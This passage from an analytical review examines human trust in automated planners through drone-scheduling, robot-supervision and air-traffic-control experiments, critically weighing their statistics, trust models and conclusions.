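Operators helped with searching, where the planner looked only a short distance ahead, but not with tracking, which depends on quick calculations about several moving targets and vehicles at once. The planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time, which left little to improve, and operators could influence tracking only indirectly. Destroying a target followed fixed rules once the operator had identified it as hostile, so that left little room for improvement too.

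Some of the 30% gain in area may have arisen because frequent replanning held the planner back. The vehicles search in their spare time, and each replan can give them new tracking and attack tasks that use it up. With longer intervals between replans, the obedient baseline covered more ground, and at 120 seconds it covered about as much as the nine operators did. The researchers didn't test intervals longer than 120 seconds, so the planner might have done better still with those.

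At 120 seconds, the nine operators covered no more ground than the baseline but found over 20% more targets. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people were better at judging where to search, when to go back to an area and when to abandon a plan that wasn't working.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from changing the plans. The nine operators edited plans and could also add their own search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither. The designers included search tasks specifically to make up for the planner's short horizon, so those tasks could account for much of the gain. If so, operators helped mainly by giving the planner goals it lacked. They couldn't have helped by reassigning vehicles, because the system didn't allow it.

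### The other 22 operators

The headline result also excludes most of the participants. The researchers grouped people by how they responded to the prompts and compared only the nine who followed the prompts with the obedient baseline. Those nine performed significantly better than the other 22. The result therefore shows what the most cooperative and successful operators could add, which may be far more than a typical operator would.

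The difference could be large. Suppose the nine found 50% more targets than the baseline and the other 22 only matched it. The average gain across all 31 would be about 15%. If the 22 instead found 20% fewer than the baseline, the average gain would be almost zero. Cummings and colleagues don't give the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

The companion paper, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), examines the people who didn't cooperate. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Poor performance was associated with negative attitudes toward drones in general, while people with video game experience tended to cooperate more and perform better.

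The study doesn't establish that distrust made these operators perform badly. People who were good at the simulation for other reasons, such as years of gaming, may have found it easier both to keep up with the prompts and to find targets. Cooperation also isn't always a sign of good judgment. In a later experiment with 48 operators, Clare found that frequent gamers were prone to trust the planner too much.

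Operators may also ignore prompts for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes a follow-up in which operators could change how often the planner prompted them. Most did, and they favored particular intervals regardless of the one they started with. More replanning led the team to destroy more targets but track them less well, so an operator's preferred interval may have helped one part of the mission and hurt another. An operator who disliked being prompted every 30 seconds might still have been happy with the plans.

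However, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of participants in the replanning experiment were frustrated with the planner. Participants said they didn't always understand what it was doing. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and a few wanted to change how it worked.

### Letting operators change the objective function

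The MIT group then tried giving operators some control over the planner's priorities. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues split 30 people into three groups of ten. One group used the planner's original, fixed objective function. The other two could choose among five goals during the mission: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search and loiter tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these two groups could select only one goal at a time, while the other could select any combination.

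The objective function gave each selected goal a weight of 1 and each unselected goal a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the planner wouldn't schedule attacks without permission. The operator's selections could change the plan dramatically. If an operator selected only area coverage, the vehicles ignored the operator's search tasks and stopped actively tracking the targets they had already found.

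Each operator flew two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same in one and changed every five minutes in the other. For example, operators had to search as widely as possible at first and destroy all hostile targets at the end.

Clare and colleagues found that the three groups performed about equally well overall, with no significant differences in the area searched, the targets found, how long targets were tracked or the hostile targets destroyed. With only ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the results don't show that control over the objective function produced better missions.

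Operators who could combine goals rated their confidence and their own performance higher than either of the other groups did. They also did better on tests of situation awareness, or how well a person knows what is happening in the mission. They were significantly better than the fixed-function group at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They answered more questions about the mission correctly, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

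However, the groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the planner's plans, so the higher confidence is weak evidence of greater trust in the planner. Having more control may have made people feel better about their own work, much as Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a forecasting model if they could adjust its answers.

The single-goal group had more mixed results. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when searching was the top priority, its members found more targets than either of the other groups. But the single-goal group had to keep switching goals to get plans they could accept, making about 28 changes per mission compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Three of its members destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Operators could change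 the objective function easily, but they could also set it badly or forget to change it back.

Clare and colleagues describe a smaller, earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions with software that took 20 to 30 seconds to search for a plan. Their instructions encouraged them to destroy valuable targets quickly. By that standard, the best plans came from a version that didn't let them change the objective function. But participants gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control, and they trusted its solutions more. They explained afterward that they had also considered things like risk, which the instructions hadn't emphasized. Whether their plans were worse therefore depends on whether a commander would have agreed with them about the risk.

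### Whether the distrusted plans were any good

Clare and colleagues conclude that when plans did not seem "logical" to operators, trust in the planner fell regardless of the plans' quality. This is a common complaint about opaque planners, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The researchers asked about workload, performance, confidence and satisfaction with the plans, but did not ask for a separate rating of trust or ask how strange individual plans looked. The evidence comes mostly from written comments by a few participants.

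Those comments don't show that the plans were good either. One participant complained that the planner "makes some obviously poor decisions" and had to be tricked into doing things. Another didn't understand why it left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. Perhaps the idle vehicles were short of fuel, or the unassigned task required the armed drone. In that case the operator didn't know about a constraint, as with drone B's range, and an explanation could have restored trust. But the auction might also have produced a poor division of tasks, or the objective function might have put too little weight on the task the operator cared about. In either of those cases, the operator would have lost trust because of a real weakness in the planner.

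The planner's solutions, which Clare and colleagues call "optimized", came from an optimization algorithm but were not necessarily optimal. CBBA guarantees only half of the best score, and the search paths were optimal over only four waypoints. The earlier experiment also showed that capable operators could find considerably more targets than the planner found on its own. Some distrust of this planner was therefore justified, especially of its search locations, though distrust of its tracking would have been much harder to defend.

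A simulator lets researchers separate how a plan looks from how good it is. In the replanning experiment, the targets followed fixed paths that the researchers knew and the operators didn't. Whenever an operator changed a plan, researchers could save the state of the mission and ask the operator how strange the planner's version looked and how much they trusted the planner. They could then run the mission forward from that state once with each version. If trust fell after strange-looking plans that turned out better than the operator's version, that would support the familiar complaint that operators distrust good plans because they look illogical. If the operator's version usually did better, the drop in trust would suggest that operators were calibrating their trust well.

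## How trust changed during simulated missions

Unlike the experiment with adjustable goals, a later one described in Clare's 2013 thesis tracked operators' trust. It used the same simulator and planner. Clare also tried to raise or lower operators' trust before they started, to find out whether those who trusted the planner less would benefit more from it. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) reports part of the results.

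### The 48-operator experiment

The 48 participants were 18 to 32 years old, and nearly all were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each completed a tutorial, a 15-minute practice mission and then two 20-minute missions with four vehicles and ten hidden targets. The orders changed every five minutes, as in the previous experiment.

After the tutorial, 16 participants read favorable comments about the planner, 16 read unfavorable comments and 16 read no comments. Psychologists call this priming, which means showing people something that influences how they judge what comes next. Both sets of comments were real and described the same software, and they came from people who had flown the earlier missions. The favorable page described the planner as very fast and easy to use. The unfavorable page reported that 53% of earlier participants had disagreed with its plans, and it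 included the complaints about idle vehicles and having to trick the planner.

During the missions, a graph compared the area searched so far with a red reference line. Participants were told in training that the line showed the average of previous users. Half of them actually saw the average of an earlier low-performing group, which had searched 53.2% of the map by the end, and the other half saw the average of a high-performing group, which had searched 76.6%. For each participant, the graph was up to date in one mission and two minutes behind in the other.

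Every two minutes, participants used a small window to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the planner. After both missions, they filled in the twelve-item trust checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury.

### What the comments did to trust

| Average trust | Favorable comments | No comments | Unfavorable comments |
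|---|---|---|---|
| After practice (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 5.44 | 5.13 |
| During the missions (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| Checklist at the end (−28 to 44) | 15.3 | 14.1 | 9.3 |

Favorable comments raised initial trust 13.8% above that of the control group, which read nothing. Trust was about 6% lower in the group that read unfavorable comments, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

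Clare suggests that people may raise their trust in automation because of what others say about it, but lower it only after working with it themselves. However, participants first rated their trust after the practice mission, when they had already worked with the planner for 15 minutes. The unfavorable comments could have lowered trust at first, and the practice mission could then have restored it.

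The favorable group still had higher trust on average during the missions, but the three groups did not differ significantly on the final checklist. Clare concludes that the effect of the comments didn't last. That may be true, but the checklist is a different measure from the ratings, and scores varied widely within each group. With only 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of six points between the favorable and unfavorable groups.

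The unfavorable group made serious mistakes more often. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or, against orders, a hostile one, and 11 of those missions belonged to this group. Clare thinks its members probably had less attention to spare. They took 61% longer than the favorable group to answer a message in the fifth minute and 46% longer in the eleventh. But the control group was just as slow in the eleventh minute and made far fewer mistakes, so lack of attention may not be the full explanation.

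### Falling trust and rising coverage

Overall, participants' trust in the planner fell during the missions. Afterward, 42% said their trust had decreased and 17% said it had increased. Another 21% said it had gone both up and down, and 17% reported no change.

Throughout the missions, participants expected more of the system than they thought it delivered. Their ratings of its performance fell faster than their expectations did, and the gap between the two grew to about 10%.

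This may have happened partly because searching slows down as a mission goes on. At the start, almost everywhere a vehicle goes is new ground, but later it increasingly crosses ground the team has already searched. Clare calculated that a planner covers new ground at a rate proportional to the share of the map still unsearched. In the obedient baseline, where the operator accepted every plan, that share was about 44% at the end of the mission, so the planner would have been covering new ground at only about 44% of its initial rate, even though it was working as well as ever. An operator who didn't allow for this could have thought the planner was getting worse.

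Participants searched 63.0% of the map on average, compared with 56.2% for the obedient baseline. The best mission reached 85.0%. However, 16 of the 96 missions (17%) searched less than the baseline, so some operators may have done better by leaving the planner alone. The baseline figure comes from a single mission, and a second run might have given a slightly higher or lower one.

Area searched is also an incomplete measure of success, because the goal is to find targets. In earlier data from the simulator, area searched accounted for about 60% of the variation in targets found.

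### Paths that "didn't seem logical"

The participants' written comments suggest why they lost trust. About 35% wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner's choices. One wrote that the planner sometimes sent vehicles "in directions that didn't seem logical" and would have preferred them to search the mostly unsearched west of the map. Another participant's trust fell "every time I saw a path on the screen that I was not expecting". Others lost trust when the planner left tasks unassigned or chose low-priority tasks over high-priority ones.

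Clare suggests that the planner may have been accounting for factors operators didn't understand, such as each vehicle's refueling needs, speed and capabilities. The same kind of model mismatch makes drone B's assignment look wrong to someone who doesn't know its range. This could explain many of the complaints about assignments, because the four vehicles were very different.

But nobody checked whether the disputed plans were optimal. The participant who wanted to search the west may have been right, since the planner looked only four waypoints ahead. Or the nearby vehicles may have been low on fuel. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the comment alone.

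The trust ratings can't show what caused a drop in trust either. Operators rated the planner as a whole, and two minutes was long enough for them to see several plans. A drop could have followed an odd path, a lost target or a message from the command center.

Not every surprise lowered trust. One participant trusted the planner more after seeing that changing its priorities changed its assignments. Another wrote that it was easier to "just trust" the planner when a lot was happening, though Clare notes that this comment may reflect greater reliance rather than greater trust.

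The five participants with military experience had an average trust score of 0.8 on the final checklist, compared with 14.3 for the other 43. Clare suggests that military operators may lose trust faster because they are used to thinking about the possible consequences of a bad decision. But the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085), and five people are too few to draw firm conclusions about military operators in general.

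Clare also reports a regression in which military experience predicted lower trust (p = 0.002). Clare appears to have counted each person twice, once per mission, although everyone filled in the checklist only once. Counting each person once would give a p-value of about 0.03. Clare cites an earlier study in which civilians and military personnel tested a maritime collision-avoidance tool and afterward did not differ significantly in trust.

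### The Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling model

The experiment also tested a computer simulation called the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model. Clare developed it to help designers predict how changes to training or software would affect a mission without testing each change on people.

The model treats the map as 4,150 cells and calculates how quickly the vehicles search new ones:

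new cells per second = (planner's search speed + operator's contribution) × share of cells still unsearched

Clare used the obedient baseline to estimate the planner's search speed at 2.9 cells per second. An operator who adds 2 cells per second to this speed would search about 76% of the map in 20 minutes, while one who subtracts 0.5 would search about 50%.

The simulated operator notices changes in this rate after a delay and compares it with the rate they expect:

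perceived performance gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) / expected rate

If the operator expects 5 cells per second but perceives 4, the gap is 20%. Expectations then drift toward what the operator perceives, so someone who sees poor performance for long enough comes to expect it.

The model turns the gap into a judgment of how capable the planner is, from 0% to 100%. A larger gap means a lower judgment, and the drop is steepest over a middle range of gaps. Trust then moves gradually toward that judgment:

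change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) / τ

Here τ is a time constant for trust inertia, the tendency of trust to change slowly. Suppose an operator's trust is 80%, their judgment of the planner drops to 40% and stays there, and τ is 300 seconds. After 300 seconds, the operator's trust will have fallen only to about 55%. Trust will also take time to recover if the planner improves.

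Clare fitted the model separately to each of the 60 missions in the adjustable-goals experiment. The median τ was about 300 seconds, but values ranged from 1 to 1,200 seconds, the length of a mission. Some operators may really have changed their minds almost instantly and others hardly at all. But the individual values are uncertain because these missions included no trust ratings, so Clare had to infer τ from operators' actions and the area they searched.

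In the model, operators with less trust create more search tasks and request new plans more often, which helps the mission up to a point. In the data Clare used, low performers created about 2.4 search tasks every two minutes, with an estimated contribution of −0.5 cells per second. High performers created about 4.4, with an estimated contribution of 2 cells per second. One assumption in the model is that the extra search tasks caused the better performance, but skilled operators may simply have created more tasks and also placed them better.

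Intervening also takes time. In the model, operators contribute much less once they are busy more than about 70% of the time, and nothing when they are busy all the time. The search then slows, the performance gap grows, trust falls and operators intervene even more. Low trust can therefore improve a mission or start this cycle, depending on how much spare time operators have.

When Clare ran the model with different levels of initial trust, operators who started between 25% and 50% searched the most. Clare acknowledges that these percentages have no practical meaning outside the model. They also depend on the planner. Some swarm-control algorithms need time to settle after each change, and frequent intervention can make them work worse. With a planner of this kind in the model, performance dropped sharply once initial trust fell below 50%.

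The model doesn't include how plans look, so an odd plan affects the simulated operator's trust only if it changes how quickly the vehicles search new ground. The participant who lost trust on seeing an unexpected path did so before the plan's results were known. The model therefore can't show whether optimal plans lose trust because they look illogical, though it describes how operators might lose trust when the results disappoint them.

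### Predictions and results

Clare's main hypothesis was that operators would do better if they reached an appropriate level of trust early in the mission. The planner had known weaknesses, so for most people this would mean trusting it less. In the adjustable-goals experiment, operators had been less satisfied with the plans in the highest-performing group of missions than in the lowest-performing group. Clare used the model to predict how much of the map the participants would search under each condition.

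| Condition | Predicted area searched | Actual area searched |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable comments | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| No comments | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Favorable comments | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Low reference line | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| High reference line | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Immediate feedback | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Delayed feedback | 63.1% | 65.1% |

None of the predicted differences appeared in the full group of participants. The three comment groups searched almost the same area, and so did the two reference-line groups. Participants searched slightly more ground in missions with delayed feedback than in those with immediate feedback, the opposite of the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

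The model may still be right about trust despite these failures. Clare had assumed that unfavorable comments would lower initial trust by 23%, but they hardly changed it, so the experiment didn't test what happens when trust drops that much. The delay was also a weak test because operators could still see on the map which areas the vehicles had recently searched.

The high reference line was supposed to make operators expect more and intervene more often. Instead, people who saw it rated their expectations and the system's performance lower than people who saw the low line. They were also less confident in their own performance, and 79% of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the low-line group. One stopped using the graph because they were always below the line.

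The gap between expectations and perceived performance was about the same in both groups, and trust didn't differ significantly either. This fits the model's assumption that trust depends on the gap. But the low-line group happened to include more frequent gamers, who tended to give higher ratings, so the line may not have caused all the difference in expectations.

Clare reran the model using the small difference in the gap that the ratings did show, and its predictions then matched the area searched. This match is weaker evidence than correct original predictions would have been, because Clare already knew the results.

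Some of the model's assumptions fit the ratings better. Expectations adjusted more slowly than perceived performance, and trust fell as the gap grew. In the highest-performing group of missions, trust started fairly low and changed little. In the lowest-performing group, it started higher and gradually fell to about the same level. Clare concludes that the low performers recognized the planner's weaknesses too late to make up for them. But their trust may also have fallen because their missions were going badly.

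### Frequent gamers

The prediction about comments was more accurate for the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. Gamers who read unfavorable comments searched 66.0% of the map on average, compared with 59.6% for those who read favorable ones. Clare, Cummings and Repenning report this difference as a 10% gain. Both figures are fairly close to the model's predictions of 68.6% and 60.3%.

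The gamers' behavior also fits the model. Those who read unfavorable comments trusted the planner less during the missions, created more search tasks and requested new plans more often than those who read favorable comments. They averaged 381 mouse clicks per mission, compared with 277. The comments made no significant difference to how the other 30 participants behaved or performed.

Clare suggests that gamers tend to overtrust automation, and that the unfavorable comments brought their trust closer to the right level. Gamers did start the missions with higher trust than other participants, though their trust later fell to a similar level. Clare also suggests that the comments reminded gamers of a habit from games, where they often have to manipulate the software to get what they want. Gamers were faster with the interface too, so they may have had more time to act on any doubts.

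The evidence for the 10% gain is weak, however. Only five gamers read unfavorable comments and six read favorable ones. Each flew two missions, and the statistical tests treated all 22 missions as if a different person had flown each one. Even so, the difference in area searched was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). None of the experiment's original hypotheses concerned gamers, which makes a chance finding more likely.

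After the practice mission, gamers who had read unfavorable comments trusted the planner slightly more than gamers who had read nothing, so the unfavorable comments do not appear to have lowered initial trust. Trust in both groups differed much more from that of gamers who had read favorable comments. Neither comment group differed significantly from the control group in area searched, so favorable comments may have worsened gamers' performance without unfavorable ones improving it.

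The comments made no measurable difference to the area the 48 participants searched, so the published abstract's claim that priming had a "substantial impact on system performance" doesn't hold for the experiment as a whole. A safer conclusion is that praising an imperfect planner can make people trust it more without making it more useful, and might lead some of them to intervene too little.

### Estimating trust continuously

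Even trust ratings taken every two minutes can miss changes in between. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate trust from an autonomous system's performance, so that operators would need to report their trust less often.

The 51 participants supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square region 50 kilometers across. They controlled how widely the robots spread out. A wider formation moved faster but was worse at detecting survivors. Participants also solved subtraction problems and reported whenever their trust rose or fell, in steps of 5 percentage points. If they went 45 seconds without a report, the simulation paused to prompt them for one.

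Like Clare's model, theirs makes trust depend on recent performance and on previous trust. In its main form, the equation is

T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P + G

where T is trust and P is performance, which compares the recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark based on the average rate so far. A determines how much trust carries over from one moment to the next, B determines how strongly it responds to performance, and G is a constant. The model uses one set of values when performance is below the benchmark and another when it is at or above it. This allows trust to fall quickly and recover slowly, or the reverse, whereas Clare's model uses the same time constant in both directions.

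The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and sorted people with similar values into three groups: ambivalent (59.2% of participants), pessimistic (32.6%) and optimistic (about 8%). The ambivalent group's trust carried over similarly after good and bad performance, though it responded more strongly to bad performance. The pessimistic group tended to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, while the optimistic group did the opposite. The optimistic group's values are especially uncertain because it contained only about four people.

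In every group, A was between 0.97 and 1.00, which means that trust at each moment depended mostly on trust the moment before. This supports trust inertia, although participants could report changes only in small steps, which may have made their trust look steadier than it was.

Williams and colleagues then used the models to predict trust in each person's second session. The group models' largest errors were smaller than the largest error from a single model for everyone. But a small group is less likely to include someone whose trust is very hard to predict, so part of this improvement could have come simply from dividing people up. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the largest errors were also smaller than those from models fitted to each individual. The researchers think the individual models had fitted quirks of the first session that didn't recur in the second.

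The method is not yet ready to monitor trust during a mission. The software would first need enough information from a new operator to choose a group, and the researchers left live estimation to future work. They hope an autonomous system could eventually use such estimates to guide its supervisor toward an appropriate level of trust.

A mission planner's performance alone may be a poor guide to how much operators trust it. In the pessimistic group, the fitted value of B was negative, so better performance slightly lowered the model's estimate of trust. Something other than the rate of finding survivors probably affected these people's trust, or the model fit them poorly. A monitor that relies on performance would also miss the immediate effect of an unexpected path on trust, because its estimate would not change until the path affected the search results.

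## Experiments that vary how well a plan matches expectations

In the simulated missions, the researchers didn't control how odd the plans looked, and some of the odd plans may also have been poor. Two other research groups deliberately varied how well the plan matched expectations. One gave people a faulty map and asked them to supervise a robot that had the correct map. The other showed air traffic controllers their own earlier decisions, disguised as advice from a computer.

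### A robot with a better map

Zahedi and Sreedharan ran the first of these experiments to test their idea that a robot should follow expected plans until people trust it. Participants supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, the robot had a task on a grid map, such as taking coffee to a room, and the instructions said it should take the shortest path. But the participants' map differed from the robot's and had a different shortest path.

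The experiment treated the robot's map as correct, so the robot's optimal plans were the best available. Participants saw no reasons for the robot's choices, although a note on the screen warned them that the robot might understand the map differently.

At the start of each round, participants chose between watching the robot and labeling images. They earned 100 points if the robot succeeded and another 100 for labeling, but lost 200 if it failed. Those who watched could stop the robot if it seemed to be going wrong, which earned them 50 points. Assuming watchers catch every failure, labeling earns more points on average when the robot succeeds more than 60% of the time. A participant who trusted the robot therefore had good reason to label images instead of watching it.

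After each round, participants rated from 0 to 10 how predictable the robot was, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The researchers averaged the four answers and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

They recruited 79 people, nearly all of them computer science and engineering students, for four conditions.

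| Condition | Plans the robot followed | Recruited | Left after exclusions | Trust from round 1 to round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | Expected plans while trust was 0.5 or lower, optimal plans above that | 24 | 18 | Rose |
| Always expected | The best plan on the participant's map | 18 | 10 | Rose |
| Always optimal | The best plan on the robot's map | 17 | 13 | No significant change |
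| Random | Either plan, with equal probability | 20 | 11 | No significant change |

The researchers excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of its behavior. Judging by the reported statistics, 52 people remained. The rule makes sense, but it removed the people most willing to leave the robot alone. The groups also lost different shares of their members, which makes them harder to compare.

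### The rule behind the trust-aware plans

The trust-aware robot's behavior comes from a model with four levels of trust. At each level, the person watches the robot with probability ω, which falls as trust rises. If the robot follows the expected plan, trust goes up one level, or stays put if it is already at the top. If the robot follows an unexpected plan, there are three possibilities:

- Trust rises one level with probability 1 − ω.
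- Trust stays the same with probability ω × P.
- Trust falls one level with probability ω × (1 − P).

The first case covers people who didn't watch the robot and only learned that it had succeeded. P rises with the plan's explicability score. For the experiment, the researchers set P to zero for optimal plans, so anyone who watched the robot carry out an optimal plan would lose trust.

Using data from the other three groups, the researchers estimated that people watched 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust, 64% at the second, 52% at the third and 23% at the highest. An optimal plan would therefore lower trust 64% of the time and raise it 36% of the time at the second-lowest level, but lower it only 23% of the time at the highest. The robot's best policy is to follow expected plans at the two lower levels and optimal plans at the two upper ones. They got the same policy for most of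 the settings they tried.

The model also implies that if a robot always follows optimal plans, after many rounds about 42% of its supervisors would be at the lowest level of trust and 26% at the highest. Supervisors with the lowest trust watch most of the time, so they keep seeing strange plans, while those with the highest trust mostly just hear that the robot succeeded. The always-optimal group's final ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that alone doesn't show that the group had split in two.

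### Trust that failed to grow

In the last round, average trust was 0.74 in the trust-aware group, 0.546 in the random group and 0.385 in the always-optimal group. The trust-aware group's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant.

However, trust in the always-optimal group did not grow between the first round and the last, but it did not fall significantly either (p = 0.85). The experiment therefore shows more clearly that strange plans can stop people from coming to trust a robot than that they destroy existing trust. Even the difference in trust growth between this group and the trust-aware group was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though it became significant when the researchers removed one possible outlier. The experiment could also have missed an early drop, because participants first rated their trust after the first round, when many had already seen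 a strange plan.

One of the four trust questions was about how predictable the robot was, so a strange plan could lower the score even if the participant still believed the robot would do its job. But that question could account for at most 0.25 of the 0.355 gap between the trust-aware and always-optimal groups, so the other answers must account for some of it.

The optimal plans were also stranger than most plans an operator is likely to see. In three of the four tasks, the robot's optimal plan was impossible on the participant's map. In the fourth, it looked possible but wasteful, with a cost of 19 instead of 13. The swap that sends each drone to its farther target also looks inefficient but possible. People have more reason to suspect a fault when a robot seems to break the rules of its map, so milder surprises might damage trust less.

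The groups also saw plans that differed in strangeness, because each level of trust had its own task. Participants with little trust kept getting the first tasks, where the optimal plan looked impossible. Those who reached the highest level got the fourth task, where the optimal plan only looked long. Part of the trust-aware group's advantage may therefore come from seeing less surprising optimal plans, not just from seeing expected plans first.

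Participants who stopped the robot collected their 50 points but never found out that the plan would have worked. They missed evidence that could have changed their minds, as does an operator who rejects a good plan.

### What it costs to meet expectations every time

People also came to trust the robot that always followed the expected plan, and the growth in their trust did not differ significantly from the trust-aware group's. But the average total cost, which combines the cost of the robot's plans with the minutes people spent watching, was 3,170 in the always-expected group and 156 in the trust-aware group.

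| Task | Cost of the expected plan | Cost of the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 500 | 19 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the fourth task, where the route that participants thought had a low cost ran into rubble. Participants who trusted the robot got this task repeatedly, so gaining their trust raised the total cost. In the other tasks, the expected plan's cost ranged from a third more than the optimal plan's to slightly more than twice as much. The twentyfold difference in the totals is therefore a poor guide to how much cost a real planner would add by following expected plans. That depends on how wrong the operator's model is and whether its mistakes involve high-cost actions.

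### Controllers judging their own solutions

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, which controllers call a conflict, there are usually several safe ways to resolve it. The controller can change the heading, speed or altitude of one or both aircraft.

Designers have tried to make automated advice resemble what controllers do. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the Controller Resolution Assistant, which ranked possible solutions using strategies common among controllers. In small trials, controllers liked it overall but spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred. Preferences also varied by location, so advice that suits the average controller may not suit the one using it. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change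 the aircraft's altitude.

Westin and two colleagues therefore proposed matching advice to the individual controller. They called the degree of match strategic conformance. It covers both the solution and the apparent reasoning behind it, since the controller can't see the software's actual reasoning.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reported the first test, part of a European project called MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation). Sixteen controllers from Shannon, Ireland, first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated traffic scenarios. About three weeks later, they handled the same conflicts with advice they believed came from a computer. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterward that they hadn't recognized their own solutions in the advice.

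The researchers produced the advice by replaying controllers' solutions, without an algorithm. Half of it was the controller's own solution to the same conflict. The other half was a colleague's solution, which was safe and workable but turned or slowed a different aircraft, used another kind of maneuver or turned the aircraft the other way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

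| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement with the advice (standardized score) | +0.234 | −0.234 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. They isolate the effect of unfamiliar advice better than the robot experiment does, because both kinds of advice looked the same on the screen and neither appeared impossible.

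However, the experiment doesn't show that controllers reject better advice because it is unfamiliar. A colleague's solution was different but not necessarily better, and Westin notes that some solutions to these conflicts may have been more efficient than others. The researchers measured acceptance and agreement, but not trust.

Traffic mattered about as much as familiarity. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. The gap in agreement between their own solutions and their colleagues' was also smaller in busy traffic (0.33 compared with 0.61), though this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.095). Westin suggests that the controllers didn't fully evaluate the advice under time pressure. If so, operators may be most likely to reject a strange plan when they have time to study it, and may accept one that is wrong when they are busy.

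### Why controllers rejected themselves

The controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports 61 rejections out of 256, or 23.8%. Westin reports 64, or 25%, which fits the 75% acceptance rate.

Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, but they also rejected about a quarter of the advice that copied their own solutions. If the same reasons for rejecting advice applied in both cases, the mismatch with the controllers' own solutions accounts for less than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions.

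The instructions may explain some of these rejections. Controllers were told that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and were encouraged to look for solutions they preferred. They may also have been inconsistent, or reluctant to take advice from anyone.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) followed up on these possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller resolved the same conflict between two aircraft approaching at right angles four times by hand, with other scenarios in between to hide the repetition.

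The controllers appeared more consistent when the researchers described their solutions broadly. Eleven of the 14 were consistent in where they sent the first aircraft they moved, with seven always sending it behind the other aircraft and four always sending it in front. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller may therefore keep the same general strategy but vary the details, so a replay that copies the details of one occasion may look wrong on the next.

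Asking controllers what they prefer may not help either. Seven of them consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other, but when the researchers later asked how they would prefer to resolve the conflict, nobody chose that arrangement and four chose the reverse. A planner that learned its operator's expectations from a questionnaire could therefore build a model that doesn't match the operator's behavior.

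The five experienced controllers also took part in a test of whether the source of advice matters. The researchers presented the same solutions as coming from either another controller or automation. This design comes close to separating the effect of model mismatch from a general reluctance to trust algorithms. Participants rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, but only four people provided complete data, so the result is only weak evidence that the label matters.

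### A weaker result in the follow-up

The follow-up also retested whether controllers prefer familiar advice. The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that didn't (66.7%). The difference was not statistically significant. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which covers the same trainees, also reports the effect as not significant.

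The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no room for familiarity to make a difference. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one said they had "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The controllers may have regarded any safe solution as good enough, or simply have been cooperating with the experiment.

The familiar advice may also have matched the controllers' own solutions less closely than in the first study. The researchers based it on patterns across each controller's four solutions instead of exact replays, and they later found other patterns that described some of the controllers better. The follow-up is too small to overturn the first study's result, but it adds little independent support for that result.

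### Machine-learned advice in MAHALO

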